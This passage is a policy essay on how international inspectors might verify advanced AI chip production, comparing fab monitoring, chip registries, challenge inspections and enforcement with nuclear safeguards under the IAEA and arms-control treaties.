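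If an owner stopped ordering parts for a machine, inspectors would have a reason to ask what had happened to it. The owner might have scrapped it, stripped it for spares or moved it to a hidden fab that employed its own engineers. Inspectors could check the first two explanations by asking to see the remains.

These records will become less useful as China makes more of its own lithography machines. Inspectors could still track imported parts, such as lenses, as long as those machines need them. Once China makes every part itself, the only good option would be to inspect the factories that build the machines.

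### What a fab could hide in a day

The Additional Protocol usually gives a state 24 hours' notice of a visit. That is too little time to remove a fab's machines but enough to remove its products. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab and goes through hundreds of steps. A small hidden fab making 2,600 wafers a year would therefore hold about 650 unfinished ones, which would fit into 26 standard carrying cases. Staff could drive them away overnight, but this would ruin many of the wafers because some steps must follow within hours of the previous one.

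An agreement could require states to declare every advanced fab, whatever it makes. Inspectors who found an undeclared fab could then prove a violation from its machines alone. If the rule covered only fabs that made AI chips, the owner could remove the wafers and claim the site was an unfinished phone-chip factory.

Fabs declared as making phone chips are harder to check, because their machines are lawful and only the product could be forbidden. Giving inspectors access at two hours' notice, as the Additional Protocol allows when they are already visiting a nuclear site, would help, but permanent counters on the lithography machines would help more.

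Inspectors would also have to work in a different order during a visit. The Additional Protocol requires them to take environmental samples first at an undeclared location, which would waste a visit to a suspected fab.

### Why chipmaking leaves no useful dust

Small amounts of uranium gas escape from pipes and valves in centrifuge plants, react with moisture in the air and settle as dust. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains several billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235. A share of 20% means that someone has enriched the uranium. Some particles remained in the Kalaye Electric workshop even after Iran renovated it.

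A fab arranges silicon, copper and other widely used substances into a pattern without changing their isotopes, and the pattern leaves the building with the wafer. The residue is mostly solvents, fluorine compounds and metals that other factories use too. EUV machines produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, but the solder in any electronics workshop also contains tin. Samples might show that a building had once made chips or display screens, but not that the chips were for AI. Baker counts this lack of distinctive traces among the major differences between nuclear and AI verification, finding "no obvious analogues" to the particles that centrifuges scatter.

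The closest equivalents to uranium dust are objects that carry the chip's pattern, such as photomasks, broken wafers and rejected dies. A standard lithography machine can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once. An H100 processor fills nearly all of that area, while about eight phone processors would fit in it, so an inspector could tell the two apart on a finished wafer without a microscope. But a fab's staff can collect masks and broken wafers in an afternoon, which nobody can do with uranium dust. A designer can also split an AI processor into several smaller dies, which would look less unusual.

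### Finished chips as evidence

Tearing down a finished chip can give inspectors some of the information that a uranium sample would. If laboratories found an AI processor whose transistors matched no process at any certified fab, inspectors would know that an uncertified fab existed, but not where it was.

Chips are difficult to get because they stay in the servers where their owner installs them, whereas uranium particles spread through a building and stick to workers' clothes. Inspectors might get a chip from customs officers, a repair company, a defector or a data centre they had a right to visit.

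A hidden fab might also copy a certified fab's process so closely that a teardown could not tell their chips apart. A register of chip identities, which Belfield and several others propose, could still expose the hidden fab's chips. Any AI chip missing from the register would point to theft or undeclared production, and inspectors could check a chip without taking it apart. A forger could copy a genuine identity onto the chip, but inspectors would notice if they found the same identity twice. But the digital keys that would prove a chip's identity are not fully secure, and Harack and colleagues describe serious open questions about how well they resist tampering.

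Teardown is a poor way to check that certified chips contain required control features. Harack and colleagues explain that no known technique can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and that nobody can prove two chips identical. If inspectors took apart 50 chips from a batch of 10,000, they would learn what was in those 50, but the manufacturer could have put a different circuit in some of the others. This limitation matters less in the search for an uncertified fab, because a single unexplained chip is enough to justify an investigation.

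### Protecting a fab's secrets

TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect the companies' home governments to treat any leak as an economic and perhaps military threat. They doubt that states will accept joint verification of the most advanced chip production unless someone finds a way to do it without revealing those secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes the same conflict between transparency and security for AI verification in general.

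How serious the conflict is depends on what inspectors need to know. To estimate output, they need the number of wafers that pass through the lithography machines and the size of the dies on them. But most of the valuable knowledge is in the recipes, which set the temperatures, gas mixtures and timings of hundreds of steps. So inspectors could read sealed counters and look at sample wafers while the company covered its control screens and kept them away from most of the production line.

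Nuclear inspections offer precedents for protecting secret designs. Baker notes that states have accepted inspectors and video cameras close to secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, the host opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing technical details. A 1998 IAEA report quoted by Baker found no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. Employees have been a greater danger than inspectors. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Chip companies seem to have a similar weakness, since former ASML engineers reportedly joined China's EUV project.

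Harack and colleagues describe a newer method, in which a fab would make cryptographic "commitments" to its production records. Every night, the company would run that day's machine logs through a one-way function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and give inspectors only the string. Inspectors could later ask for the logs from a few random days, run the same function on them and check that the strings matched. The company would reveal very little and could not rewrite any log later. It could still enter false figures on the day, so inspectors would have to compare the logs with the counters and with deliveries of materials.

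Secrecy is a stronger objection to checking what the circuits do, because inspectors would need to follow the design and its manufacture in detail. A method for these checks would take time to develop. Harack and colleagues point out that work on equipment to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory began years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

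### Ageing chips and changing definitions

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so plutonium that North Korea hid around 1990 could still be used in a bomb today. Chips lose their value much faster. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile the most advanced chips, because newer generations make them uncompetitive within a few years. A hidden stock that inspectors missed therefore matters less over time, although better algorithms partly offset this by making old chips more useful.

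The pace of change also makes the rules harder to write. Unlike uranium-235, an AI chip has no fixed definition, and designers have an incentive to stay just below any numerical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips partly by the speed at which they exchange data, and Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its A100 accelerator with slower connections.

A chip agreement could let a technical body update its definition of an AI chip without a new treaty. The IAEA's Board has a similar power over the Additional Protocol's lists but went 25 years without using it, so the agreement would need a procedure that changed the limits by majority vote or automatically. Alternatively, the agreement could define the fab instead of the chip and require inspections of any plant that can print patterns below a certain size. That limit would go out of date more slowly and be harder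 to evade, but it would subject many manufacturers that had never made an AI chip to inspection.

### Fabs in countries that stay out

A country outside a chip agreement would not violate it by building an advanced fab, just as India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues warn that any agreement short of a global one has to account for what non-members can do.

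Suppliers can put pressure on such a country. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, and later made full safeguards a condition of most nuclear trade. In 2008, however, they exempted India, which had still not joined the NPT but wanted to buy reactors and was becoming an important partner for the United States.

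Belfield proposes similar pressure for chips through a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met international standards. Belfield expects members to support this because none of them would want to lose business to a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. The threat of losing supply should work on a country that imports its chips. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent it. The threat would have much less effect on a country with its own fabs, which is the kind of country inspectors would be most concerned about.

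### Binding the United States and China

The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers can choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to apply, as Mayhew notes. This division helped make the treaty possible. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, among them Sweden, Australia and Japan. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union responded with a "tacit partnership" to limit the spread. Both governments wanted to restrict other countries, and they could do so without opening their own weapons plants.

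A chip agreement could not exempt the United States and China from inspection, because inspectors would then miss most of what the agreement was meant to cover.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent, because each side inspected the other. According to Baker, the 1972 agreements relied on satellites and other national technical means because the Soviet Union regarded inspections as espionage. In 1987 it accepted inspectors at missile bases and factories. The inspectors visited only declared sites, and each government used its own intelligence to look for secret ones. Neither the NPT nor these treaties gave anyone the right to search a great power for a hidden factory.

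The Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies to the United States, Russia and China, lets members request searches of each other's territory, called challenge inspections. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that a search would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand one in return. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore have a legal model for such searches but no practical experience of using it.

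### Who accuses, who judges and who acts

The United States and China would supply most of the tips about each other's fabs, and each might exaggerate. Other sources could reduce the reliance on these tips. Toolmakers would know where their machines were, though they might lose business by reporting a customer. Krawec suggests a public database modelled on one that IAEA analysts use. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then confirm or reject each entry. Krawec rates the public database as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission.

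For fabs, such a database might include building permits, job advertisements and customs records. Governments in other countries could examine that evidence themselves, which they can't do with a secret satellite photograph. The database would reveal little about a project that a state had kept out of public records from the start.

Someone would then have to decide whether a tip justified a search. Harack and colleagues warn that states can abuse challenge inspections by requesting them for unrelated reasons, so the rules for filtering requests matter a great deal. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The second rule suits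 a search for fabs better, because a large power can usually find enough allies to prevent a majority but can seldom win over three-quarters of a council.

The choice of inspector also matters. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine a site, from indirect verification, in which they check that a national regulator is doing its job. International civil aviation relies largely on indirect verification. States with secrets to protect will probably prefer this method, which could be adequate for counting chips at a known commercial fab but would be useless against a fab that the regulator's own government was hiding.

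Punishing a violation is even harder. The Security Council could not act against the United States or China, since each has a veto. Suppliers could respond without a vote by withholding parts, engineers or memory, which would soon disrupt an advanced fab. But this threat works only if the violator still has supplies to lose. The United States and its allies already deny China EUV machines and many other tools, so Washington would have to restore some of that trade before it could threaten to cut it off. If the United States were the violator, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could withhold many of the supplies its fabs need, but all four depend on American military support and would be reluctant to do so.

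The remaining response is to leave the agreement. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. Russia had begun work on it about five years earlier. Russia denied the charge, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew. Although American monitoring did not save the treaty, Baker tentatively concludes that it was adequate, because the United States discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial advantage.

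### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA became prominent in 2023, with support from company leaders and the UN secretary-general. Most concern AI systems and data centres more than fabs, but the arguments are also relevant to chip production.

Belfield makes a detailed case for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA both inspects nuclear energy and promotes it. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, with inspections of data centres coming last. Some critics say that software is too intangible to inspect, and Belfield replies that training an advanced model takes enormous physical resources. Others say that the IAEA failed, and Belfield replies that it has been remarkably successful according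 to most assessments. That is fair for declared nuclear material, but the IAEA's record of finding undeclared sites on its own is much weaker.

Belfield also admits that the case depends on AI progress continuing to require more computing power. If better algorithms or dispersed training changed that, the proposals would be "much less motivating". Belfield expects the agency to begin without China because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and fears of espionage. An agency of American allies could certify its members' fabs but could not inspect the Chinese fabs that worried them most.

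The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think chips do not, because smugglers already move them in large numbers, Chinese companies will eventually catch up, and more efficient methods reduce the need for the best hardware. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used technologies.

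The UN Scientific Advisory Board disagrees, listing the ability to restrict access among the main reasons to base verification on computing hardware. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Chips are easier to restrict than nuclear equipment today because so few companies can make them, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls can gain time. Smuggling is weak evidence about hidden fabs, since the smuggled chips came from known factories. The prospect of China catching up is a much better argument, because foreign suppliers' records would then reveal far less.

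Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a single nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its performance. This makes it harder to say how much hidden production should count as a serious violation, but it also means that inspectors need not find every chip. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might change the comparison by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. People who expect such a system soon have much more reason to want nuclear-style inspections.

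In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage likes the idea of an agency but doubts that it could prevent a crisis. Brundage wrote the essay while bombs were falling on Iran, even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about the country's nuclear programme. Governments disagreed instead about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not measure. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own version. For example, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but be unable to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature.

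Brundage thinks chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear material, since the world has one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. Speed is the greater worry, because the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, whereas a dangerous change in an AI system might take hours or even seconds.

Chip production is much slower than nuclear production. A new advanced fab takes about three years to build. Converting a phone-chip fab would be quicker, but even with the masks ready, the first AI wafers would take about three months to make. Inspectors who visited every month could therefore discover the change at least two months before the fab finished its first AI chip. Inspectors in Iran gave governments far more warning, measuring a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% for four years before June 2025. Governments spent much of that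 time in talks that produced no new agreement, and the bombing began before the talks had ended.
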